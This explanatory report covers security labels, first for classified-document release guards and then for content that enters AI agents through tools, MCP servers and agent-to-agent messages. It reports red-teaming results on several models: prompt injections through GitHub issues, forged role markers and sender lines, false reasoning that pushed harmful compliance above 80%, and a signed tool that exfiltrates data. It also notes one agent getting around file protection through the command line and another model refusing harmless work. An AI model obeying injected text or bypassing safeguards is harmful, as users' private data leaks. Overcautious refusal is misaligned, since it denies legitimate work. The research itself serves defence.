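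Many leaks can go undetected even when an audit sample contains no errors. In the earlier example, the guard ultimately released 9,960 objects, ten of them under-labelled. A sample of 299 would miss all ten about 74% of the time. The auditor could then correctly report an error rate below 1%, but that limit would allow almost 100 leaks.

The result also describes the whole stream, so one careless office may go unnoticed. Testing 20 offices separately to the 1% limit takes 5,980 documents. An organisation with too few auditors for this could sample more heavily where labels are least certain, for example among new originators or unusually large files, as long as it keeps a random sample from everything else. Without the random sample, it would learn nothing about the releases it considers safe.

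Random sampling works poorly against someone who mislabels rarely and on purpose. If an insider sends one Secret file among 10,000 releases, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it, and a sample of 2,995 has a 30% chance. If the insider does this every month and auditors draw a fresh sample of 299 each time, there is about a 69% chance that they miss all twelve files in a year.

Releases can also meet the error-rate target and still do enormous damage. One bad release in 10,000 is 0.01%, a tenth of the stricter limit above, and that release could be the entire operations plan. *Automated U.S Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (2017) notes that insiders are hard to stop because their access appears legitimate. A traitor will also choose a file that looks ordinary to an auditor. Sampling still has some deterrent effect if nobody can predict which releases will be read, so the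 guard should draw the sample after release and keep an exact copy of everything it sends.

### Containing a wrong release

Since some wrong labels will get through, the organisation has to limit how much a single wrong label can expose. If the guard accepts only data with a signed label, investigators can trace every release to the key that signed its label. Limits on volume also reduce the damage. If each signer may release 5 megabytes a day, an insider needs 400 days to send a 2-gigabyte archive. The limit won't stop a one-page secret from getting out, and people who need to send maps or images will require exceptions, which somebody other than the sender should approve.

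Holding non-urgent documents overnight also helps, because a slower and more thorough checker can examine them, and an originator who notices a mistake that evening can still cancel the release. The patrols can't wait that long for the road report, so the guard would need a separate queue for urgent documents, and the insider will claim that documents are urgent to avoid the delay.

Suppose an auditor finds on Tuesday afternoon that the list of six roads went out that morning. The guard's log records the file's hash and destination. Administrators on the Restricted network can search their servers for that hash and delete any matches, but the search misses any copy that someone has edited or saved in another format, because its hash is different. Asking all the soldiers to delete the list would reach more copies, but it would also reveal to everyone that the list matters.

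The organisation can prepare for a recall by encrypting objects before they leave. The guard releases the list in encrypted form, and a key server sends the key to an authorised reader's software each time someone opens it. Once administrators discover the mistake, they can set the server to stop sending the key. If some readers should keep access, or if software may have stored the old key, administrators can re-encrypt the copies they control under a new one. Patrols out of radio contact need stored keys, so if these last 12 hours, patrols may be able to open the list for that long after access is withdrawn. Neither measure helps if a soldier has photographed the screen or remembers the list. It may then be better to change the secret, for example by choosing another route for the advance.

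Administrators must also prevent further wrong releases from the same source. They can remove the signer's key from the guard's list of keys allowed to sign Restricted labels, which takes effect at that guard immediately. The signer can still sign Secret labels, and earlier signatures stay valid. Revoking the certificate is right if someone may have stolen the key, but it would be excessive for an honest mistake and would make originators less willing to report their errors.

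Staff can then check the archived copies for earlier cases of the same mistake, reviewing everything the same person labelled and searching other people's releases for similar lists. If the cause was a gap in the classification guide, they can correct the guide, add the case to the checker's training documents and run the retrained checker over past releases. Each further wrong release they find needs its own recall.

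## Labelling the content that enters an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that search the web, read a mailbox or change a file. The program adds each tool's result to the text from which the model chooses its next step, so the user's request, a colleague's e-mail and a stranger's web page all end up in one sequence. Models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions that somebody else has written into the rest of the text. Writing such instructions to steer an agent is called prompt injection.

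*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis from Brown University, describes an attack through GitHub, where programmers keep software in public or private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in his public repository. In one of them, the attacker praises the project and suggests improving it by reading all of the author's other repositories and adding what they reveal about him to the README, the project's front page. The agent lists his repositories, opens a private one and publishes its contents in the public README.

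The software around the model could have detected the problem from two labels. A confidentiality label specifies who may read a piece of data, so one on the private file would rule out copying its text to a public page. An integrity label specifies whether data comes from a source trusted to influence actions, so one on the issue would rule out letting a stranger decide which repositories to open. The agent needs both labels because the issue is public and would pass a confidentiality check, while the private file is the owner's work and would pass an integrity check.

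Private data can also leak without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the treatment in its message to colleagues. Everything the agent read came from a legitimate source, so an integrity label would not have prevented the leak.

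### Who plays the originator

On a military network, the officer who writes a report also gives it its first label. With agents, the author and the labeller are usually different. The author of a web page may be an attacker, so the agent's software cannot let the author decide how far to trust the text. An officer may be careless or disloyal but has at least been vetted, whereas anybody can publish a web page.

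Confidentiality is a partial exception, because someone who shares a document online chooses who may open it, and an agent's software can copy that list of readers into a label. The software can also accept a stranger's claim if the claim only adds restrictions, but a claim that loosens a restriction needs a trustworthy source. If an unknown sender marks an e-mail as private, the worst result is that some work is blocked.

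That leaves the user, the agent's developer and the provider of each tool. The user knows that the clinic appointment is private, but has no time to label everything the agent reads. The developer knows which tools the agent has, but has not seen the data that will pass through them. The tool provider's software handles each item and may have a record of who sent it or who is allowed to open it, but the provider is often another company that the user has little reason to trust.

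Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed work up to April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They found eight published designs in which people label data, tools or agents, and recorded who assigns the labels in each.

| Who assigns labels | Design | What gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| End user | CaMeL | Agents and tools, according to what they may do |
| End user | PFI | Agents, sorted into trusted and untrusted |
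| Developer or administrator | f-secure-IFC | Input channels, as trusted or untrusted |
| Developer or administrator | AgentArmor | Tools, through a registry of their properties |
| Developer or administrator | Doshi and colleagues | Tools, by capability, confidentiality and trust |
| Security expert | Fides | Every input, for both confidentiality and integrity |
| Security expert | SafeFlow | Data, on an ordered scale |
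| Software proposes, a person verifies | Permissive information-flow analysis | The paths along which data flows |

None of the eight designs relies on the author of the incoming text to label it. Wang and colleagues call it a strong assumption that end users can say which tools or agents deserve trust. Some of the designs depend on security experts, whom most users of agents don't have.

The survey also covered 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that none offers trust labels to its users. Most of them ask the user to approve actions or restrict where the agent may work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the labels and how users think about their data, because designs that ask less of users have not reached products either. They worked from public documentation, so other companies could be using labels internally, as they mention Salesforce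 does.

### Labels by channel and labels declared by the tool

The simplest way to label incoming content is by the channel that delivered it. The agent's software can distinguish text from the user's keyboard, a web search or the company's price database, and can give everything from one channel the same label. A stranger can't change this label by writing something on a web page, because the label doesn't depend on the page's text. Gjertsen's single-level modules work the same way.

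Labelling content by channel is weak because one channel can carry content from many people. A mailbox holds messages from the user's manager and from strangers. Labelling the whole mailbox untrusted stops the agent from acting on the manager's request, while labelling it trusted lets a stranger give the agent orders. Content also moves between channels. When the user pastes a web page into the chat for a summary, the page's text arrives as user input. A stranger's invitation may be in the user's own calendar, and researchers have steered an agent with instructions hidden in a calendar event's description.

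A tool can declare finer labels because its software has the details. For example, a mail tool can check which domain sent each message, because mail servers commonly sign outgoing mail with their domain's key. The agent's software could then treat mail from the company's own domain as more trustworthy than other mail. But a genuine message from a colleague may include text she forwarded from a stranger, and the domain's signature covers that text too.

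In Ntousakis's design, SAMOS, the developer or administrator gives each tool a "high" or "low" confidentiality level for what it reads and another for what it writes. He found these labels too coarse for GitHub's file-fetching tool, which can open both public and private repositories, so neither level is right for every call. He suggests that the tool could return a level with each file, which means changing the tool and relying on what it returns. Alternatively, the provider could split it into one tool for public files and one for private ones. Administrators could then label each tool in advance, but the model would have to choose the right one. SAMOS assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

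That assumption is about the tool, but an integrity label on the tool's output is about who wrote the content. In the README attack, GitHub's file and issue tools worked as intended and returned a stranger's text unchanged.

### Four hints about a tool's behaviour

Both the attack and SAMOS involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. A tool provider runs a server, and the agent uses the provider's tools through a program called a client. When the client requests the list of tools, the server sends a description of each one. Since March 2025 this description can include four hints about how the tool behaves.

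| Hint | What it tells the client | Default if missing | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may make changes | Skip the confirmation for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether changes can destroy something | They can | Warn the user before running the tool |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call is safe | It isn't | Retry a safe call after a failure |
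| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does | Examine the results for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, like those of a guard that refuses unlabelled data, but the maintainers acknowledged on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that many servers omit the hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even the project's own example server, which shows developers how the protocol works, had hints on only one of its 18 tools until olaservo (2026) contributed *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. omgitsads (2025) proposed setting `openWorldHint` on the tools in GitHub's server that return text written by users, so that clients could warn people about it. Clients should already assume this hint by default, so the change matters most for those that ignore the default.

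Only `openWorldHint` relates to the integrity of what a tool returns, and it applies to the tool as a whole. None of the hints covers confidentiality, so a calendar server has no standard hint for marking the clinic appointment as private. A fixed hint also has to describe the tool's worst case, so a provider has to mark a tool that can both read and delete files as destructive, even for calls that only read. Another proposal, SEP-1862, would let a client query the server about a particular call before making it.

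The specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a provider can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The protocol's maintainers disagreed about how useful hints were under this rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered during the original review "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name. The maintainers settled on calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

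The blog post argues that a display name is useful from any server, because the worst outcome is a bad name. Hosmer's caution seems better founded where people approve tool calls by name, since a user may approve a tool called "Read calendar" without looking further. A client can safely follow a hint that calls for more care, whoever supplied it, for example by warning the user about a tool marked destructive. But a read-only mark from an unknown provider is no reason to skip a confirmation.

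In practice, according to the post, most clients treat a server as trusted if the user chose to install it, and make no further distinctions. Installing a free tool from the internet therefore acts as an endorsement (a deliberate exception that raises an integrity label), though the user may not realise it.

A hint on one tool also cannot show what that tool makes possible alongside others. The post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An e-mail search that is harmless in one session may become part of a theft once the user adds a tool that posts to the web. To detect this risk, a client needs labels that it can combine across tools, and software that acts on the result.

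### Proposals for labels on the data itself

Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, whose companies had found gaps in the protocol while running it in production. The version submitted in November 2025 would annotate each result to show whether it was private, sensitive or drawn from an open source, whether there were signs of malicious activity, and where the data came from. Requests would carry annotations too, so that a server could identify how sensitive the incoming data was. In the README attack, GitHub's file tool could then mark each file as private or public without being split into two tools.

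SEP-1913 is not part of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which founded an interest group led by Morrow and Reichel, still listed it as a draft in April 2026. The group can only make recommendations, and it has not decided whether tool responses should carry annotations at all.

Adopting the proposal would not solve the trust problem, because a dishonest server could return a private file without the private mark. The maintainers' test is whether a proposal's value depends on the annotation being true. If it does, they say it should be a contract enforced elsewhere, for example in the authorisation layer. A confidentiality label that decides whether data may leave seems to fail this test if it is only a hint.

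Doshi and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that every MCP server be required to carry labels stating at least what its tools can do, how confidential its data is and whether its outputs are verified. A tool that can't determine whether an event title contains personal information could label it "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user. Companies would trust the labels on their own tools. For outside tools, they could accept only trusted vendors or require somebody to certify the labels before connecting the tool. Software might eventually check some of the labels against the tool's code.

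Making labels compulsory ensures that clients always find one, but not that it is accurate. Providers in a hurry might mark everything public, or everything private, as originators on military networks do. Certification would help, but it has to cover each new version of a tool and can hardly cover data that the tool has not yet handled. To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues used a formal model to search for sequences of calls that would leak private data despite the rules, and found none. The model does not check the labels, however, so if the calendar tool labels the clinic appointment public, the rules will let it through.

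*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with tools that nobody has labelled. Treating all unlabelled data as untrusted and secret blocks a lot of legitimate work, and treating it as harmless lets data leak. APPA records the label as unknown and resolves it only when an action depends on it.

In APPA, a label consists of a set of people who may read the data and a level of trust. When data is combined, the result may go only to people allowed to read every part and takes the lowest trust level among the parts. Suppose an agent's session already contains data that Ana, Bob and Carl may read, and the agent then calls an unlabelled calendar tool:

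1. The calendar result enters the session as an unresolved source. The known readers are still Ana, Bob and Carl, and the software remembers that the calendar's label is missing.
2. The agent drafts an e-mail to Bob. Sending it requires knowing whether Bob may read everything in the session, so the software now needs the missing label.
3. It runs a "cast", a function that the operator has approved for working out such labels, perhaps by looking up who may see the calendar. If the cast returns Ana and Bob, the session's readers become Ana and Bob, and the e-mail may go.
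4. If no approved cast exists, or the cast fails, the software blocks the e-mail.

The operator also sets a ceiling for each cast, such as never declaring data readable by anyone outside the company. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no cast can widen the known label, and that postponing the decision never lets through an action that complete labelling would have stopped. The second proof assumes that each cast returns a label at least as strict as the right one. If only Ana should see the calendar but a cast returns Ana and Bob, the label is too loose but still within the ceiling, and the e-mail goes to Bob. Whoever writes and approves the casts now does the labelling instead of the tool provider.

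### How GitHub rates content by its author's standing

GitHub uses integrity labels in its Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on repositories, for example to sort incoming issues. A gateway between the agent and GitHub's data gives each issue, comment or pull request (a proposed change to the code) one of five levels, which GitHub documents in its reference pages.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
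| Merged | Changes accepted into the project's main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from past contributors and people contributing to the project for the first time |
| None | Content from newcomers to GitHub and people with no link to the project |
| Blocked | Anything by an account on the project's block list |

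The repository's maintainers set a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it before it reaches the model. In public repositories the minimum is "approved" by default. With that default, the gateway would have removed the issue in the README attack from the list the agent received, if the issue came from a stranger. Private repositories have no default minimum.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains why the levels depend on who wrote something and who endorsed it. It argues that filters looking for suspicious wording have to keep up with attackers who rephrase their text. The rating by author ignores wording and labels content by its origin, with maintainers' endorsements as a second basis.

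This comes close to the user-facing labelling that Wang and colleagues found in none of the 21 products they examined. It may be easier to adopt because GitHub already records each author's relationship to a project, so most labels take no effort.

Maintainers can adjust the result by listing trusted or blocked accounts, or by attaching an approval tag such as "human-reviewed", which raises an item to "approved". A refusal tag lowers the item to "none" and overrides any approval, and a block overrides everything. An optional feature lets a maintainer approve a comment with an emoji, by default a thumbs-up or a heart. People also use a thumbs-up to thank someone or agree with a point, so a maintainer who has forgotten about the feature may approve text for an agent without meaning to.

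The approval is also not bound to the text the maintainer read, whereas the signature a guard checks binds a label to its data. On GitHub, whoever opens an issue can edit it later, and the published rules for working out an item's level don't withdraw an approval after an edit. As those rules read, a stranger could post a harmless issue, wait for the approval tag and then add instructions for the agent. A hash of the text the maintainer read would expose the change.

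GitHub Next concedes that the scheme depends on the maintainers. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything he posts from it is rated "approved". A stranger's error log is presumably also rated "approved" when an honest maintainer pastes it into a comment, since the level depends on the account that posted it.

Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a software vendor's blog post, describes an attack that the security firm Noma disclosed in July 2026 as GitLost. A public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. At the time of the post, GitHub's agentic workflows recorded the secrecy of data from private repositories but did not enforce it, so they could not stop an agent from copying one repository's contents to another. A workflow meant to help the public has to read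 what strangers write, so its maintainers cannot simply raise the minimum level for the content it reads. Protection then depends on limiting what the agent may read and where it may write.

### Signed tools

Tool providers can sign their software so that an agent's operator can verify who published it and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature covers any hidden code too. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed MCP tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The tool works as advertised, but it also keeps what it receives. If the agent gives it a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in the next, it adds the salary sheet to the request that carries the invoice, even though the service was cleared to see financial documents and not personnel records.

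Aun and colleagues tested the tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and internet addresses a tool may use. With its controls in the operating system's kernel switched on, it stopped a direct transfer to an unlisted address every time. In three trials under each of its seven configurations, it stopped none of the transfers hidden in permitted requests. They do not regard this as a bug, because the defence controls where data goes, not which data is sent. They also generated 91 malicious variants. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

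Such a tool also makes the labels on its replies unreliable. Systems such as Fides and CaMeL label a reply mainly by which tool produced it and what went into the current call. A reply about the invoice therefore gets the invoice's label, even if the tool has added data from the salary sheet. In one test, CaMeL labelled a reply as public even though it contained data from an earlier call.

Their remedy is to limit the data that the tool's code can access. Each call runs in fresh copies of the tool, which start without any user data and receive only the data that their destination is allowed to have. Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, against 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences they compared. The organisation running the agent supplies the labels and clearances. If it has labelled the salary sheet as a financial document, the copy that talks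 to the outside service will receive it.

### Signed provenance manifests

The content itself can also arrive with a signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching a signed provenance tag, called a manifest, to a photograph, video or other file. The manifest lists statements about the file, such as which device or program made it and what edits followed, and contains a hash that ties them to the file's contents. A camera maker or software company signs the manifest, much as an officer's software signs a label and a hash together.

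Whether the statements are true depends on the signer, as with a signed label. Even if they are true, a photograph can mislead an agent that reads the text in it. For example, a camera can correctly sign a picture of a poster printed with instructions for AI agents. The agent's software can use the manifest to record where the picture came from, but a valid signature is a poor reason to give the words on the poster any authority.

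A signer can mistakenly sign content from another source, as a Nikon camera did in 2025. In August Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. In September a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could include a picture from a camera without the signing feature and sign the result as its own. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

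The camera used its own key to sign a picture it had not taken; nobody had stolen the key or forged the signature. Timestamps, which help after a theft, therefore could not separate the genuine photographs from the others. Revoking every certificate withdrew support from all of them. An agent's operator who had checked a photograph in August and stored the result as a label would have had to check it again to learn of the revocation.

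## Tags that the AI model itself has to read and respect

If an agent's software labels a stranger's GitHub issue as untrusted, something still has to act on the label. In the simplest arrangement, the software puts the label next to the issue in the language model's input, and the developer hopes the model will take the label into account when choosing its next step. A guard checks a label against a fixed rule and so always gives the same answer, but whether a language model respects a label depends on what it learned in training.

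### One stream of tokens

The model reads a single sequence of tokens, in which role tags mark where each message begins. The usual roles are system for the operator's instructions, user for the person's requests, assistant for the model's output and tool for tool results.

Outsiders cannot forge the real tags, because the marker that opens a message is a special token that only the software assembling the conversation can insert. If a stranger types the same characters into an issue, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two layers can use this difference to find the role of any message, by going back to the latest genuine marker and reading the role written after it.

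Ordinary training doesn't force a model to identify a message's role by its tag. The tag, style and format nearly always agree in training conversations, so a model that guesses the role from the style does as well as one that relies on the tag. The two models behave differently when somebody writes a message whose style or format doesn't match its tag.

A wrapper for untrusted content is easier to forge than a role tag because it is ordinary text. The software puts a sentence or a pair of delimiters around a web page or e-mail to warn the model not to follow instructions inside it, and an attacker can write similar text. The hints that come with MCP tools are also easy to forge if a client merely shows them to the model.

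The software can identify which tool returned each piece of text, so it can easily attach an authentic and correct tag, but getting the model to obey the tag is much harder.

### Spotlighting and the instruction hierarchy

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, is one of two methods from that year that shaped most later work. It alters outside text so that the model can see throughout where the text came from. It can put delimiters around the text, insert a special mark between the words, or encode the whole text. A tag at the top of a long web page may be thousands of tokens away from an instruction near the end, whereas a mark between the words is always close by. Encoding is harder to imitate because everything the attacker writes arrives encoded, but the model has to decode it without mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak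 Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting as one layer, together with an attack detector and other controls.

The other method, from OpenAI researchers, trains the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results. The training examples include conflicts, such as an e-mail that orders an assistant to forward the entire mailbox, and the model learns to carry on with the user's request.

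OpenAI has since built IH-Challenge, a reinforcement-learning dataset for the hierarchy. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5 Mini on it raised the model's score on conflicts between system and user messages from 0.84 to 0.95. The score on conflicts between system messages and developer messages, which OpenAI ranks just below system messages, stayed at 0.86. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests in the dataset's own test. But its win rate in chat against the older model o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, which OpenAI lists under "No capability regressions".

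Researchers outside the large developers have found that many models follow the hierarchy poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions. It compared how often a model followed an instruction in the system message with how often it did so when both instructions came through the same channel. Some models followed the instruction more often when it was in the system message, some showed little difference, and some followed it less often. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts.

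A system message differs from a tool result in its role tag, position and wording. In *Position, Role or Label*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied these one at a time, collecting almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each required a different way of capitalising the same field names. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which the hierarchy ranks below both the operator and the user.

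When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models that followed either one chose the earlier line 72% to 95% of the time. The role tag had less effect than its designers intended. In tasks where the model chose a tool or a place to save a file, models followed a policy less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same words were in a user message with a written label. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were trained in the hierarchy, did follow the operator's line in most conflicts when they acted. The tests used everyday conflicts with no attacker involved. The models had at most 122 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

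The user would seldom learn that two instructions had conflicted. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that settled such a conflict mentioned it or hedged. Incidental features such as language also affect which instruction a model follows. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average increase across the models was three points.

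### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

A model that obeys a stranger's text may have recognised it as tool output and obeyed anyway, or may have treated it as coming from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to tell these apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token.

The researchers put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role tags (system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its answer). They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations for each role and converts the sums into probabilities. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations.

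The researchers next applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using the model gpt-oss-20b. They changed the tags and left the words alone:

| Tags around the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" for the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

In the last case, the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2%, although every word carried a user tag. Ye and colleagues then ran a version of the test more relevant to agents, placing the user's messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. Across four open models, the probes assigned 76% to 88% probability to the user role and never more than 20% to the tool role.

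To test whether this affects behaviour, they added false reasoning, written in the style of the model under attack, to harmful requests. When the requests came alone or with standard tricks, six OpenAI models complied with 0% to 4% of them. With the false reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the false reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is the best evidence that style was a cause.

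To test agents, the researchers hid a command in web pages telling the agent to send out a secret file, and varied the text around it. Some versions claimed the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% in the highest group.

Ye and colleagues found that style usually outweighed the tag, which is slightly weaker than their conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Tags do change the activations, or the probe could not have been trained, and moving user text into tool tags somewhat lowered the probability that the probe assigned to the user role. Ye and colleagues ran the probes on four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and other features of the surrounding text might partly explain the correlation in their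 agent experiment.

They also argue that developers' defences work mainly by teaching models to recognise known attacks. A model trained to distrust requests to upload secret files will resist many injections, but it may also refuse when a user really wants the upload.

### Imitating style, imitating format and detecting both

Edelman and colleagues divide the cues that models rely on into content and structure. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message, such as a short command that sounds like something a user would write. Structure cues are the markers around a message, and a model that relies on them may accept imitation markers typed in ordinary characters.

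To separate the effect of a message's content from that of its markers, the researchers asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool. In some conversations they had merged several real messages into one, so that the content suggested the wrong role. In others they had filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. The reverse was true of GPT-5.4.

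An attacker can imitate both at once. The researchers tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents do office tasks while reading text from attackers. They measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the real user asked for it and when the request was hidden in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time for the real user and 29.7% for the attacker, a difference within the margin of error. The rates were 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4, and 34.8% and 22.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

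This test gave the attacker more freedom than AgentDojo normally allows, because the tool results could contain any characters. AgentDojo's standard format escapes, or rewrites, some characters that could be mistaken for formatting. With that format, the attack on Opus 5 failed, while GPT-5.4 still complied with the attacker 87% as often as with the user. With another common format that also uses escaping, the attack worked on Opus 5 again, 84% as often as a genuine request did. A developer who tested only the standard format could have concluded that Opus 5 was safe from this attack.

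Training against one kind of imitation gave little protection against the other. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. Each copy did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on content improved only slightly against a few imitation markers and not at all against those in Qwen's own format. The copy trained on markers did not improve against misleading content.

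Their detector compares the true role of each token, which is available to the software that assembles the conversation, with the role the model assigns to it. A linear probe estimates the assigned role, and the software raises an alarm if part of a tool result registers as user text. A guard's content checker similarly compares a document's label with its own estimate, but in the detector's case the label is certainly right, and the software checks for a misreading by the model.

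The probe worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks in them. At false-alarm rates below 1%, it caught more held-out attacks than probes trained on real injections. Asking the model who had sent a passage also worked, unless the attacker included instructions on how to answer. When it did, Gemma 4 31B identified almost none of the injected passages and Qwen3.5-27B only a quarter.

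The detector cannot catch an injection that does not pose as the user, such as a web page that presents its request as a normal step in the task. It also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of commercial models usually do not have. Model developers can add such probes themselves, and Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

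### How much an "untrusted" label helps

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) provides evidence that a written label can make a large difference. Its experiments used A2A, a protocol through which one agent sends tasks to another. An attacking agent with valid access asked a target agent to install a tool and then run it, which would have let the attacker copy a planted decoy file.

The targets were three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running five Chinese language models in turn. A weak label stated only that the message had arrived through A2A. A strong label also called the sender an untrusted remote agent and told the model not to follow embedded instructions or reveal secrets, and the system prompt repeated the warning. In half the runs, the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. Han ran each combination 20 times, for a total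 of 1,200 runs, and separately tested OpenClaw and Claude Code without a label.

Each figure in the table is the share of 100 runs in which the model accepted at least part of the malicious task, including runs where the agent program then blocked it.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, forged sender | Strong label, forged sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
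| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

Compared with no label, the strong label cut acceptance by 56 points in OpenClaw and 61 in Claude Code when the attacker left the sender information alone. Han did not test the forged message without a label, so the strong label's effect on it can be judged only against the weak label. Averaged over the three programs, the strong label lowered acceptance by 36 points more than the weak one when the sender information was authentic, and by 26 points more when it was forged. The results varied widely by program. In OpenClaw the forged line made no significant difference to the strong label, while in Claude Code it removed the strong label's advantage over the weak one.

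The choice of model mattered just as much. With the strong label and authentic sender information, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each refused all 60 attempts, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code accepted 62%. When the attacker forged the sender, Kimi K2.7 Code accepted 95%.

Other text in the input also affects whether the model respects the label. In another test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han put a note in the agent's memory saying that the agent had already carried out a similar request. In Claude Code with the strong label, this raised acceptance from 10% to 80%. A note saying that the agent had refused such a request reduced acceptance to zero.

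To measure how the strong label affects harmless work, Han gave OpenClaw and Claude Code two harmless jobs through the same channel, with three of the models. OpenClaw completed all 240 of its runs, though some took 13 to 19 seconds longer. In Claude Code, the label reduced DeepSeek's successes at registering a simple calculator tool from 19 of 20 to 3, because Claude Code's protection of sensitive files stopped it. GLM's fell from 20 to none because the model refused every time. MiniMax completed all 20, though in several runs it used the command line to get around the file protection. GLM also completed only 15 of 20 runs of summarising a file with the label, compared with all 20 without it.

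The harmless job and the attack both asked the agent to register a tool. GLM's refusals suggest that the label made it more likely to reject that kind of request from another agent, whatever the tool did. An agent meant to accept tasks from other agents can't be much use if it treats every task as suspect.

Han's single-author preprint covers one family of attacks, and the attacker did not adapt to the labels. The unlabelled and labelled runs took place on different days, and the models' behaviour can change from day to day. In OpenClaw, the models refused 16% of unlabelled attacks, down from 39% in Han's earlier study, although none of the five models had an official new release during the tests. Han therefore ran a smaller comparison within one day, alternating runs with no label and runs with the weak label. Acceptance was 10 points lower with the weak label in OpenClaw and 17 points lower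 in Claude Code, but neither difference was statistically significant. Han did not run a same-day comparison for the strong label. That label probably does reduce acceptance, but the measured reductions of 56 and 61 points may be too high or too low.

### What developers report, and what repetition does

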